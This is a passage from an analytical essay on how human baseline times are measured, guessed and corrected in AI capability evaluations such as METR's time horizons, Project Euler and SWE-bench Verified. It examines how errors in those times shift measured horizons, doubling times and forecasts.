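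This depends on whether the baseliners had other work to go to. For a baseliner paid $80 an hour on a task that takes 4 hours on average, the success bonus is $160 and the speed bonus is $320.

| | Finishes in 3 hours | Finishes in 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without the speed bonus | $400 | $480 |
| Pay per hour worked | $133 | $120 |
| Pay with the speed bonus | $720 | $800 |

A baseliner with no other tasks gains $80 by stretching this one to 4 hours, unless the delay costs her the speed bonus. If she has other tasks waiting, she loses money by stretching it, because her hourly pay falls. Kwa and colleagues write that people gave up early to move on to more profitable tasks, so at least some had other work available. For them, the pay scheme probably shortened the measured times by encouraging slow people to quit, which removed their attempts from the average. A fixed fee per task would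 remove the reward for working slowly, but it would make giving up on long tasks even more tempting.

Witkin also cites the time people spent reading instructions and refreshing their memory of how to do things such as port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic). Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners spent over 25% of their time just refreshing their memory. Witkin takes this as strong evidence that the human times are too long. I agree if the reference population is specialists who do such work every week, but not if it is contractors starting a new assignment.

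METR did not comment before Transformer published the essay. In a general reply to critics that does not mention Witkin, METR says that it made reasonable judgement calls about human times and that consistency mattered most. It accepts that different conventions could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It also says that building tasks and timing people were both very expensive, so it did only the work needed for a sufficiently robust result. It does not discuss the hourly pay.

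### The fastest solvers

Competitions provide human times without the need to hire baseliners. Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges published in 2024, rated each challenge by how long the first team took to solve it. This is a very demanding baseline. If 100 equally qualified people attempt a problem and their times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners, the fastest will be about eight times as fast as a typical one. The first solver is also usually a team, which can divide the work.

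*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tests how much the choice of solvers matters. Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that require both insight and programming. It publishes the fastest solve times for each problem, measured from when the problem is posted until a user first answers correctly. Holmes and Schmitt calculated time horizons on 50 problems, using the geometric mean of the fastest 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 solvers in turn as the human time.

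| Solvers averaged | Typical human time | GPT-5.4 horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 hours | 2.68 hours | 2.66 hours | 1.73 hours |
| 5 | 0.43 hours | 4.28 hours | 3.38 hours | 2.57 hours |
| 10 | 0.62 hours | 7.16 hours | 4.30 hours | 4.03 hours |
| 20 | 1.05 hours | 17.93 hours | 8.41 hours | 9.16 hours |
| 50 | 3.25 hours | 107.12 hours | 37.50 hours | 44.90 hours |

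GPT-5.4's horizon ranges from 2.7 to 107 hours depending on which solvers set the baseline, even though the model's answers are the same. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro when the baseline is the ten fastest solvers or fewer, but behind it when the baseline is the 20 or 50 fastest. From the top of the table to the bottom, the typical human time rises about twelvefold, while GPT-5.4's horizon rises fortyfold. This is probably because slower solvers fall further behind on hard problems than on easy ones, which lengthens the human times most for the problems where the model begins to fail.

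The 107 hours measures time since publication, not time spent working. Someone who opens a problem the morning after it appears has a night's sleep included in their result, and the fiftieth-fastest solver may have started days late. Holmes and Schmitt prefer to use the five fastest solvers, who probably started soon after publication. They think the resulting horizons are probably underestimates, since a wider group of strong solvers would take longer. These horizons are also imprecise. GPT-5.4's horizon of 4.28 hours has a 90% confidence interval from 2.74 to 10.14 hours, because few of the problems are hard enough to show where it fails.

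Holmes and Schmitt also estimated the cost of the AI's work, and there they counted its failures in full. They divided all the tokens (fragments of text) that a model generated on a problem by its number of correct answers, which is the constant-rate formula with tokens in place of hours. The median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. If we treat these medians as averages, a model that succeeds half the time uses 3.5 times as many tokens per correct answer as its successful attempts alone would suggest.

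A wrong answer on Project Euler carries no explicit penalty, so a person can keep guessing until one is right, while most of the AI models could submit only one final answer per attempt. People who never solve a problem have no recorded time.

### AI help in human times

Holmes and Schmitt warn that some of the fastest human solvers may have used AI. The 50 problems appeared between May 2025 and April 2026, when capable AI tools were widely available, and nobody recorded the solvers' screens. AI help shortens the human time and so lowers the measured speedup. If a problem takes a person 60 minutes alone and 20 minutes with AI, and an AI solves it in 10 minutes, the speedup falls from 6x to 2x.

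The most recent problems are the most likely to have this flaw. The newest models attempted them, but many older models were no longer being tested by then, so AI help probably lowers the newest models' horizons most.

METR's screen recordings guard against this on HCAST. On the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, METR allowed people to use AI tools. That help raises the score an AI must match, which also makes the AI look worse.

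## When nobody was timed: assumed human times

Timing people gets more expensive as tasks get longer. At $75 an hour, the middle of METR's pay range, four attempts at a task cost $300 before bonuses if it takes one hour, $12,000 if it takes 40 hours, and about $50,000 if it takes a working month of 167 hours. If half the attempts fail, each usable time costs twice as much. Few skilled professionals can spare a month for a test anyway, so evaluators time people on short tasks and often guess how long the longest ones would take.

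These guesses matter more as AI improves. An AI's time horizon depends mostly on the tasks near the length where it begins to fail, and for the best models that length has grown from minutes to many hours.

### The guesses in METR's task suite

In the original time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues estimated the human times of 21 tasks, about one in eight. METR expanded the suite in January 2026. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five, or from 43% to 16% of the total at that length.

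METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated and calls for still longer tasks. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks rated above eight hours, and reliably solved four of them. The model's horizon was about 12 hours, and most of the human times for tasks of that length were guesses. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even that is too narrow because, as ErnestScribbler points out, METR's method treats every human time as exact. Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

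Newsroom America describes the human times for the longer tasks added in November 2026 as estimates. It also states that METR scores each task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it, but in the January suite, METR did this for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

METR had some evidence for its guesses. Each task in the original study had been completed by at least one person, to confirm that it was possible. Many of these testers were METR's own staff, and some worked under looser conditions than the baseliners. Where no baseliner had succeeded, Kwa and colleagues estimated the human time partly from how long such test runs took and partly from the measured times of similar tasks.

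A staff member who knows how METR designs its tasks would probably finish sooner than an outside contractor, which would make an estimate based on that time too short. A guess based on similar tasks also tends to be too short, because METR's measured times leave out failed attempts. Suppose an estimator expects a new task to take three times as long as a similar one measured at 6 hours, and so guesses 18 hours. If the similar task would have taken 9 hours had the slower people kept going, the guess should have been 27 hours. An AI that needs 3 hours for the new task would get a speedup of 6 times instead of 9.

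METR also revises its human times. In the January update it changed them for 26 tasks, about a sixth of those it kept from the old suite. For half of the 26, it had changed the task as well.

One of the original study's main authors argues on METR's website that the missing baselines have little effect on the study's main result, because adding random errors to the human times hardly changed it. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks. But he also passes on his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if its guesses for the long tasks are all too high or all too low.

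### What annotators assumed on SWE-bench Verified

Every issue in OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified has a human time that contractors guessed rather than measured. They sorted the issues into four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

To calculate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues needed one number per issue, so they took the geometric mean of the two ends of each range. The table compares these assumed times with those of the contractors who attempted six of the issues.

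| Label | Assumed time | Measured time | Issues timed | Measured ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 32.9 min | 4 | 8.4 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 min | – | 0 | – |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | 131.6 min | 2 | 1.1 |
| Over 4 hours | 480 min | – | 0 | – |

An AI that fixes a typical easy issue in 3 minutes has a speedup of 1.3 based on the label and 11 based on the contractors' times.

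The annotators' judgment explains only part of the factor of 8.4. They judged only that the fix would take less than 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues converted that to 3.9 minutes by treating the shortest range as running from about 1 minute to 15. If they had used 15 minutes instead, the measured time would have been 2.2 times the assumed one.

The remaining gap may come from the annotators' assumption that the engineer already knew the code a little. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), this familiarity should matter most on short tasks. The annotators' estimates may be accurate for such an engineer. Testing this would require giving engineers a few hours with the code and then timing them on the easy issues.

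The contractors also had to learn the code for the two long issues, yet they took only 10% longer than the assumed time. The assumed time may have been a little too long for an engineer who already knew the code, but two issues are too few to tell.

Short time labels on easy issues lower the time horizons of weak models the most, because those models rarely solve anything else. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger o1 had horizons of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. Because the labels lower the weak models' horizons but not the strong one's, they make progress look faster than it was.

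### Asking a model for the human time

Annotators can label a few hundred issues, but to measure speedup in ordinary use, a company would need human times for far more tasks than anyone will time people on. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) has the AI estimate these times.

Anthropic sampled 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and asked Claude how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work the AI had done in each. It told Claude to assume that this person had the right skills and tools and "all relevant context and background information", so the imagined human is an insider. In a separate prompt, Anthropic asked how many minutes the user had spent on the work with AI, including reading the answers, thinking and typing.

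Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cuts the time by about 80%. The task then takes a fifth as long, so the speedup is 5, not 1.8. Some tasks had much larger estimated gains. For example, Claude estimated that certain users took 11 minutes to develop teaching materials that would have taken a professional 4.5 hours, a speedup of about 25.

Since both times are guesses, an error common to both can cancel out. If Claude guessed twice the true time in both cases, the speedup would still be right. There is little reason to expect the same error in both, though, because the guesses rest on different evidence. Claude can see from the conversation how much the user typed and how much text there was to read, but the conversation contains nothing about a person doing the same job without AI.

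Claude can't see what happens after the conversation, so its estimates leave out much of the time people spend checking the answer and turning it into a finished product. Anthropic thinks this probably makes the estimates somewhat too high. It notes that randomized trials, though they used earlier models, have usually found smaller time savings, such as 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a slowdown. Anthropic also notes that using an imagined professional as the baseline can bias the result in either direction. Someone without Claude might have had to find a professional and explain the job, which takes time that the estimate ignores, but the professional might have done the job better.

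### Guesses against tracked time

Anthropic also tested how well Claude estimates. First it reworded the question, asking for example about an "employee with appropriate skills" instead of a "skilled professional". Across 1,800 conversations, the answers to different versions agreed closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.) This rules out wording as a source of noise, but it isn't evidence that the answers are right, since a model can make the same mistake under every wording.

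The second test used 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a program teams use to record their work. For each task, the developers had estimated the time in advance and then tracked how long it took. Claude saw only the title and description.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
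| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after seeing ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude is only slightly worse than the developers at estimating task times. This fits the first column, which measures how well the estimates rank tasks from short to long. The second column also reflects how much longer one task is than another, and Claude does much worse on that measure. Squaring the second column's correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in tracked times and Claude's account for 21%.

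The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took, yet their estimates left more than half of the variation unexplained. Even this result may overstate their accuracy, because an estimate can influence the time that follows. A developer who has promised a fix in four hours may cut corners to finish on time, or may take the full four hours when the fix turns out to be easy. An outside annotator's guess about how long a stranger would take has no such influence.

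Neither kind of correlation shows whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If Claude had guessed exactly twice the true time for every task, both correlations would be 1. But with the user's time unchanged, the true saving would be 60% instead of the headline 80%, and the speedup would be 2.5x instead of 5x.

The same error would carry through to Anthropic's estimate that current AI could add 1.8% a year to the growth of US labor productivity over a decade. Anthropic extrapolated its estimates to the whole economy by adding up the logarithm of each task's speedup, weighted by the task's share of all wages. If every task had a claimed speedup of 5 (natural logarithm 1.61) and a true one of 2.5 (natural logarithm 0.92), the 1.8% would shrink to about 1.0%.

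Anthropic found that Claude's estimates of human time on the JIRA tasks were too high more often than too low. They were also too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. Suppose a 10-minute job gets an estimate of 30 minutes, a 20-hour job gets 8 hours, and AI makes each of them four times as fast. The estimates would give a speedup of 12 times for the short job and 1.6 times for the long one. A ranking of occupations by how much AI helps them could then partly reflect how long their tasks are.

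The JIRA test also differs from the main study, where Claude read whole conversations. Seeing the finished work could improve its time estimates, because a short description often doesn't show how much there is to do. It could also make them worse, because AI models tend to write a lot, and a long answer looks like hours of human labor even if a professional would have written half a page.

### METR's model judge

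METR tried to prevent this last problem when it estimated how much Claude Code sped up the work of seven staff members. GPT-4o first summarized what the coding agent had done, keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then used the result to estimate how long an engineer with full context would have taken. METR instructed GPT-5 to count failed and abandoned work as zero and to exclude anything a person would not have had to do, such as setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced. If the agent produced a long design document, GPT-5 was to count only the time needed to reach the design.

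METR instructed the judge to treat a request as failed if the agent's attempt did not work and the user then left, but the judge tended to count the request as a success whenever the user left without complaining. It also assessed each session separately, so when a user gave up and tried again in a new session, it could count the same work twice.

METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and another staff member estimated 8 sessions from the resulting code changes and the issues behind them. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, though some were further off. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83.

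That is higher than the 0.67 that the JIRA developers achieved, and METR sets the two figures side by side. But the developers' estimates were compared with measured times, while the judge's were compared with other people's guesses about work that nobody had done by hand. Two estimators can agree because both give high estimates for large code changes. METR also found that the number of lines one staff member committed in a day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates. This is a weak check for the same reason, since an AI that writes wordy code raises both the line count and the judge's estimate.

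If the judge's estimates were double the true times for everyone, METR's range of speedups would fall from 1.5 to 13 down to 0.75 to 6.5, and the person with the lowest speedup would be slower with AI than without it. METR claims only that the method can distinguish speedups of 1, 10 and 100. It also asked several staff members at the end of the workday how many times faster Claude Code had made their work. Every answer was below the figure calculated from that person's sessions.

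A judge that estimates too high as often as too low can still inflate the total. Suppose two tasks would each take 2 hours by hand, and the judge estimates 1 hour for the first and 4 for the second. Both estimates are off by a factor of two, in opposite directions, but they add up to 5 hours instead of 4. METR adds up the estimates for each person and day in this way, so random errors push its speedup upwards. Epoch AI's study of Codex reduces the noise by using the median of its judges' estimates and sorting the results into broad groups. The median removes the effect of a single wild estimate, but not of an error that all the judges share.

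METR also warns against reading its result as a gain in productivity. People who do some tasks ten times faster probably do not create ten times as much value, partly because they also do things they would otherwise have skipped, and partly because the calculation covers only the part of the day spent with the coding agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a speedup of 4 and four hours in meetings with no speedup. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so the eight-hour day contains 20 hours of work, and the overall speedup is 2.5.

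### Thresholds in hours of assumed work

When a company bases a safety rule on a guessed human time, a wrong guess can affect its safeguards as well as its published numbers. For example, a company might promise stricter safeguards once a model can do 40 hours of expert work. To test this, it has the model speed up a slow program, and it assumes that an expert would need 40 hours to make the program run 100 times faster. The 40-hour figure is a guess, even though the company can measure the program's speedup precisely.

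If an expert would need only 15 hours, a model that reaches the mark triggers the rule too early, and the company pays for safeguards it did not intend to require yet. If an expert would need 120 hours, models that can do 40 hours of work will fall short of the mark, and the safeguards won't be applied to them. Running the test more often does not help, because the error is in the conversion from program speed to hours.

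The conversion is especially hard because later gains can take much more human effort than earlier ones. An engineer might make the program ten times faster in the first hour by removing one obvious inefficiency, then spend a week doubling its speed again. An estimator who knows only about the first hour could easily conclude that a hundredfold gain takes two hours, by assuming that the second hour would bring another tenfold gain.

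### Which guesses has anyone checked?

Some assumed times have a measured time to compare them with. Others have only another guess, or nothing.

| Assumed time | Compared with | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified label "under 15 minutes", taken as 3.9 minutes | Timed contractors | 4 issues | Too short by a factor of 8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified label "1 to 4 hours", taken as 2 hours | Timed contractors | 2 issues | Too short by a factor of 1.1 |
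| Developers' estimates of their own tasks | Tracked times | 1,000 tasks | Correlation of 0.67 |
| Claude's estimates of the same tasks | Tracked times | 1,000 tasks | Correlation of 0.46; more often too long |
| Model judge's estimates of coding sessions | Staff members' estimates | 34 sessions | Usually within a factor of 2 to 3; mostly longer |
| METR's guesses for tasks of 8 hours or more in the January 2026 suite | No measured baseline | 26 tasks | Unknown |

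No single correction would fix all of these times, because the SWE-bench labels were too low and the models' estimates were mostly too high. Part of the difference comes from who was imagined doing the work. The annotators left out the hours needed to learn the code, while METR's staff were specialists in the tasks whose times the judge was estimating.

The largest error came from the shortest tasks, where getting to know the code matters most, so there is no reason to expect the same cause to throw off the estimates for METR's longest tasks by a factor of 8. But estimators may overlook whole stages of a long project, and most of the measured times that could guide them are for much shorter work.

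METR could check its guesses for large errors without timing people on all 26 tasks. Three completed attempts at each of four randomly chosen 16-hour tasks would cost about $14,000 at $75 an hour, plus the cost of failed attempts. If people's times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners have so far, and the accuracy of METR's guesses varies by a factor of about two from task to task, these twelve attempts would probably be enough to show that the guesses are three times too long or too short on average, but would not be enough to detect an average error of a factor of 1.5.

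## What baseline errors do to levels and to trends

Nobody knows whether METR's guesses for its longest tasks are too long or too short on average. An error there would change the time horizons of today's best models, but it might not change the measured speed of progress. That speed is usually measured by the doubling time, which is how long the time horizon of the best AI models takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. For 2019 to 2025, they found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days.

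### Constant errors and growing errors

Suppose the correct human time for a task is t, but the evaluator records T = c·t^k. The constant c multiplies every time by the same factor. An exponent k other than 1 makes the error depend on task length. If k is above 1, the evaluator overstates the times of long tasks more than those of short ones, or understates them less.

An AI whose correct horizon is h succeeds with probability σ(β(log h − log t)). Since log t equals (log T − log c)/k, the same probability in terms of the recorded time is

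p(success) = σ((β/k)(log(c·h^k) − log T))

This has the same form as the original formula, so the curve fits the AI's successes and failures exactly as well as before. Nothing in the AI's results would reveal the error. But the fitted horizon is now H = c·h^k, and taking logarithms gives

log H = log c + k·log h

The constant adds the same amount to every model's value on the log scale, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The exponent k multiplies the slope, so it divides the doubling time. A true doubling time of seven months is measured as 5.8 months if k = 1.2 and as 8.75 months if k = 0.8.

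The table shows both errors for an invented series of models. In the last column, c is 1 and times are in minutes.

| Month | Correct horizon | Every human time doubled | Error grows with length (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 min | 30 min | 26 min |
| 7 | 30 min | 1 hour | 59 min |
| 14 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 28 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 5.8 months |

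Evaluators have already made errors at least as large as those in the last column. The recorded time is 1.7 times too long for a 15-minute task and 3 times too long for a four-hour one.

### What each error does to a forecast

Kwa and colleagues work through an example with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is eight doublings longer. At 218 days per doubling, an AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

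A constant error by a factor of c shifts the forecast by log₂(c) doublings. Even a tenfold error shifts it by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years in this example. The shift is shorter when progress is faster. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's horizons at 80% success are off by an order of magnitude, and puts the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by 13 months. The shape of the trend is a harder problem for forecasters, because the same analysis finds that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

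### The November 2026 reanalysis

METR's method does not account for the uncertainty in the human times that comes from failed attempts, the small number of attempts at each task, and guesses for tasks that no baseliner had completed. In the 29 November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and then to the doubling time.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more, and their confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of seven months, that would move a forecast by about eight months. Counting failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would bring the forecast date forward by two and a half to four months.

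These results fit the derivation. Even if counting failures raised the weakest model's horizon by 28% and the strongest model's by 47%, the strongest would gain only a fifth of a doubling relative to the weakest, which is very little in a trend of more than ten doublings. But a 10% error in the doubling time matters for a long forecast, because it adds up to almost half a year over eight doublings of seven months each.

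The reanalysis could not test whether METR's stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. Suppose the people who attempted 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted one-minute tasks. The recorded times span 9.9 doublings, but the times of equally skilled people would span 10.9. A measured doubling time of seven months would then correct to about 6.4 months, so progress would be slightly faster than METR reports.

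### Half the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified

The effect can be much larger in real data. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the human time estimates caused the difference, because annotators underestimated how long contractors needed for easy issues but not for long ones.

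The six issues that contractors attempted allow a rough check. From the easy issues to the long ones, the assumed time rises from 3.9 to 120 minutes, a factor of 31, while the contractors' time rises from 33 to 132 minutes, a factor of 4. Raising 4 to the power of about 2.5 gives 31, and dividing the 143-day doubling time by 2.5 gives 58 days. If the easy issues had an assumed time of 15 minutes, the top of their range, the exponent would be 1.5 and the doubling time 95 days. The observed 70 days lies between 58 and 95, so the labels could explain the whole gap between 143 and 70 days. Six issues are too few to prove this, and the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways.

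Whether the 70 days is an error depends on the reference population. The annotators imagined an engineer who already knew the code a little, while METR's contractors started with no knowledge of it. In METR's repository, contractors needed about 80 minutes more than maintainers, whatever the size of the job. If that pattern holds generally, an AI whose horizon rises from 5 minutes to 8 hours in maintainers' time has doubled its horizon 6.6 times. In contractors' time, the same rise is from 85 minutes to 9 hours and 20 minutes, which is only 2.7 doublings.

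A fixed delay matters less as tasks get longer. A rise from 8 to 64 hours in maintainers' time is three doublings, and the same rise measured in contractors' time is 2.8. For the best current models, the choice between maintainers and contractors should therefore hardly affect the doubling time, as long as contractors' early mistakes don't keep slowing them down on long projects.

### The apparent acceleration of 2025

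METR argues that even an error that grows with task length would not affect its long-run doubling time much, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the human times were three times too long for the longest tasks but correct for the shortest, 1.6 of those doublings would be spurious, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be 7.9 months.

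A trend over a single year has no such protection. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Over a full year, a 135-day doubling time gives 2.7 doublings and a 210-day doubling time gives 1.7, so the whole acceleration over the historical rate amounts to one extra doubling.

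This is why Tom Cunningham's warning about the missing baselines on long tasks is serious. If the horizons at the start of 2025 were right but METR's guesses made those at the end of the year twice as long as they should be, progress did not accelerate over the historical rate. If the guesses instead made the later horizons half as long as they should be, the true doubling time that year was about 99 days, and progress accelerated more than measured.

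Random errors can also distort the end of the trend, although they mostly cancel out elsewhere. Tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones with upward errors, so their true times are probably shorter. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual baseliners' times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true time, and 80% of guesses within a factor of four.

To estimate the effect of random error in the human times, METR added more of it, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but did not substantially change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. In a simpler check, METR capped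 all human times at eight hours, and recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

Such a correction could make recent progress look slower. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours. A rise from 5 to 12 hours in that time means a doubling every two months. If only the newer model's horizon needs correcting, the rise is from 5 to 7.6 hours, and the doubling time is about four months.

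Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, because it shortens the recorded times of long tasks most. Kwa and colleagues think this may lead them to underestimate the pace of progress. METR's correction for random error doesn't account for those failures, so the longest human times could still be wrong in either direction.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Even if human times were measured perfectly, a doubling of the horizon would not always represent the same amount of progress, because tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AIs than tasks that take 30. Nguyen and Fithian found this flat stretch in difficulty when they refitted METR's data. They predicted AI successes on unseen groups of tasks better with it than with a straight line on all 12 measures they compared.

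A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's time horizon across most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes. Correcting for this mainly affects GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moves some of their estimates outside METR's published confidence intervals. The correction changes little for the strongest models.

The human times may partly explain the flat stretch. Reading instructions and working out how to submit take up much of the recorded time on short tasks, so two such tasks with the same recorded time could involve very different amounts of work.

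Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their analysis also estimates each AI's ability on a scale that doesn't use hours. Once those estimates are rescaled, METR's published horizons match them almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is an exact match), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's trend line therefore seems to track ability well even in the range where its hours are misleading.

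The longest task in the data takes humans 30 hours. For longer tasks, the relation between human time and difficulty could be flat again or unusually steep. METR's newest tasks extend beyond 30 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Comparing AI with human reliability

METR's main measure asks an AI to succeed half the time at every task length. People don't meet that standard on long tasks either: METR's fitted curve gives its baseliners a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which the AI is at least as reliable as the baseliners. It is the length t* at which the two success curves cross:

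log t* = (β_AI·log h_AI − β_human·log h_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the baseliners. The baseliners' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so they overtake GPT-5 on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours. That length is GPT-5's horizon on the new measure, which is relative to human reliability. Across models, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Both measures use the same AI results and human task times. If both trends continued, the horizon relative to human reliability would reach a month in December 2026, and the 50% horizon would reach a month in November 2030.

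The proposal's weakness is that METR collected human attempts in order to time the successful ones, not to measure how reliable people are. Its pay scheme made it sensible for many baseliners to give up. Better-motivated people would have succeeded more often, especially on long tasks.

Errors in the human baseline can greatly change the result because the formula divides by the difference between the model's slope and the baseliners' slope. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, its curve was almost parallel to the baseliners', and its horizon on the new measure was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If the baseliners had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the horizon would have been 35.9 minutes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports both figures and warns against taking the larger one literally.

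The same curves give much steadier results when the task length is fixed. The table shows the success rates calculated from the published slopes and horizons.

| Task length | Baseliners as measured | Hypothetical stronger baseliners | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 56% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

On eight-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 is 13 percentage points ahead of the measured baseliners and 13 points behind the stronger ones. The choice of baseline therefore changes whether the model appears to have passed human level, but its effect here is far smaller than the gap between 36 minutes and 800,000 years.

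The proposal's defenders can reply that a weak human baseline is still better than a 50% threshold with no known connection to human performance. They can also point out that the choice of baseline changes the horizon far more than it changes the projected date when AI overtakes people on tasks of every length. A fit made before the Opus 4.5 result put that date in September 2026 for the measured baseliners, and in April 2027 for people who succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks. But the fit assumes that the horizon becomes infinite at some date, and the statistical support for that assumption depends heavily on which models are included. Paying people to persist on a few dozen long tasks would do more to resolve the question than fitting another curve to the existing data.

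## How the task is framed and what counts as finished

Every human baseline time is for a particular version of a task. The evaluator decides when the clock starts, how much of the solution the instructions provide, and how good the result has to be. If these choices differ between the person and the AI, the speedup compares two different tasks.

### When the clock starts

On METR's tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spend 25 to 75% of the recorded time reading instructions and learning how to submit. An AI that needs 1 minute for a task recorded at 10 minutes is 10 times faster than the human, but only 2.5 to 7.5 times faster if the human clock starts when the actual work begins.

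The human time should include reading the request, because an employee with a new assignment has to do that too. But only people taking the test have to learn METR's submission procedure. Kwa and colleagues give one figure for both activities, so a reader can't subtract only the time spent learning the procedure.

The human time recorded for a long project depends on when the project is said to have started. A scientist can count from the day she first wondered about the question or from her first experiment, and the two may be years apart. Calendar time also includes nights, weekends and other projects. A year has 8,760 hours, of which a full-time employee works about 2,000. If an AI does in one hour what took her a year, the speedup is 8,760 in calendar time and 2,000 in working hours. If she spent only a fifth of her working time on the project, it is 400. A claim about how much sooner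 the result arrives should use 8,760, while a claim about how much labor the AI saved should use 400.

### What the instructions already solve

Two issues in METR's own repository show how much task descriptions can vary. Issue 1 includes the full error message, which names the missing file and the failed command. Issue 8 has only a title and one sentence, stating that a statistical routine does not reweight runs. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on issue 1, while all three models scored 0 on issue 8. The wording can't explain the whole difference, since issue 8 also took the maintainers four times as long. But anyone who starts from a precise error message can skip much of the diagnosis.

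Whether the timed task includes diagnosis makes a large difference to the speedup when diagnosis is most of the work. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to trace a fault and 10 minutes to repair it. If she traces it herself and an AI then makes the repair in 2 minutes, the speedup is 5 on the repair but 1.07 on the whole job (130 minutes divided by 122). Both figures are correct, but only the second shows how much sooner the fault is fixed.

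Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how messy METR's tasks are. They listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or a mistake that can't be undone, and gave each task a point for every feature it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the AI models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what the human time alone would predict. On a task four points messier than average, a model with an expected success rate of 50% would succeed about 18% of the time. A time horizon measured on tidy tasks therefore overstates how well models do on messy tasks that take people equally long. Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose the messiness features partly because they expected models to struggle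 with them. They also found that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

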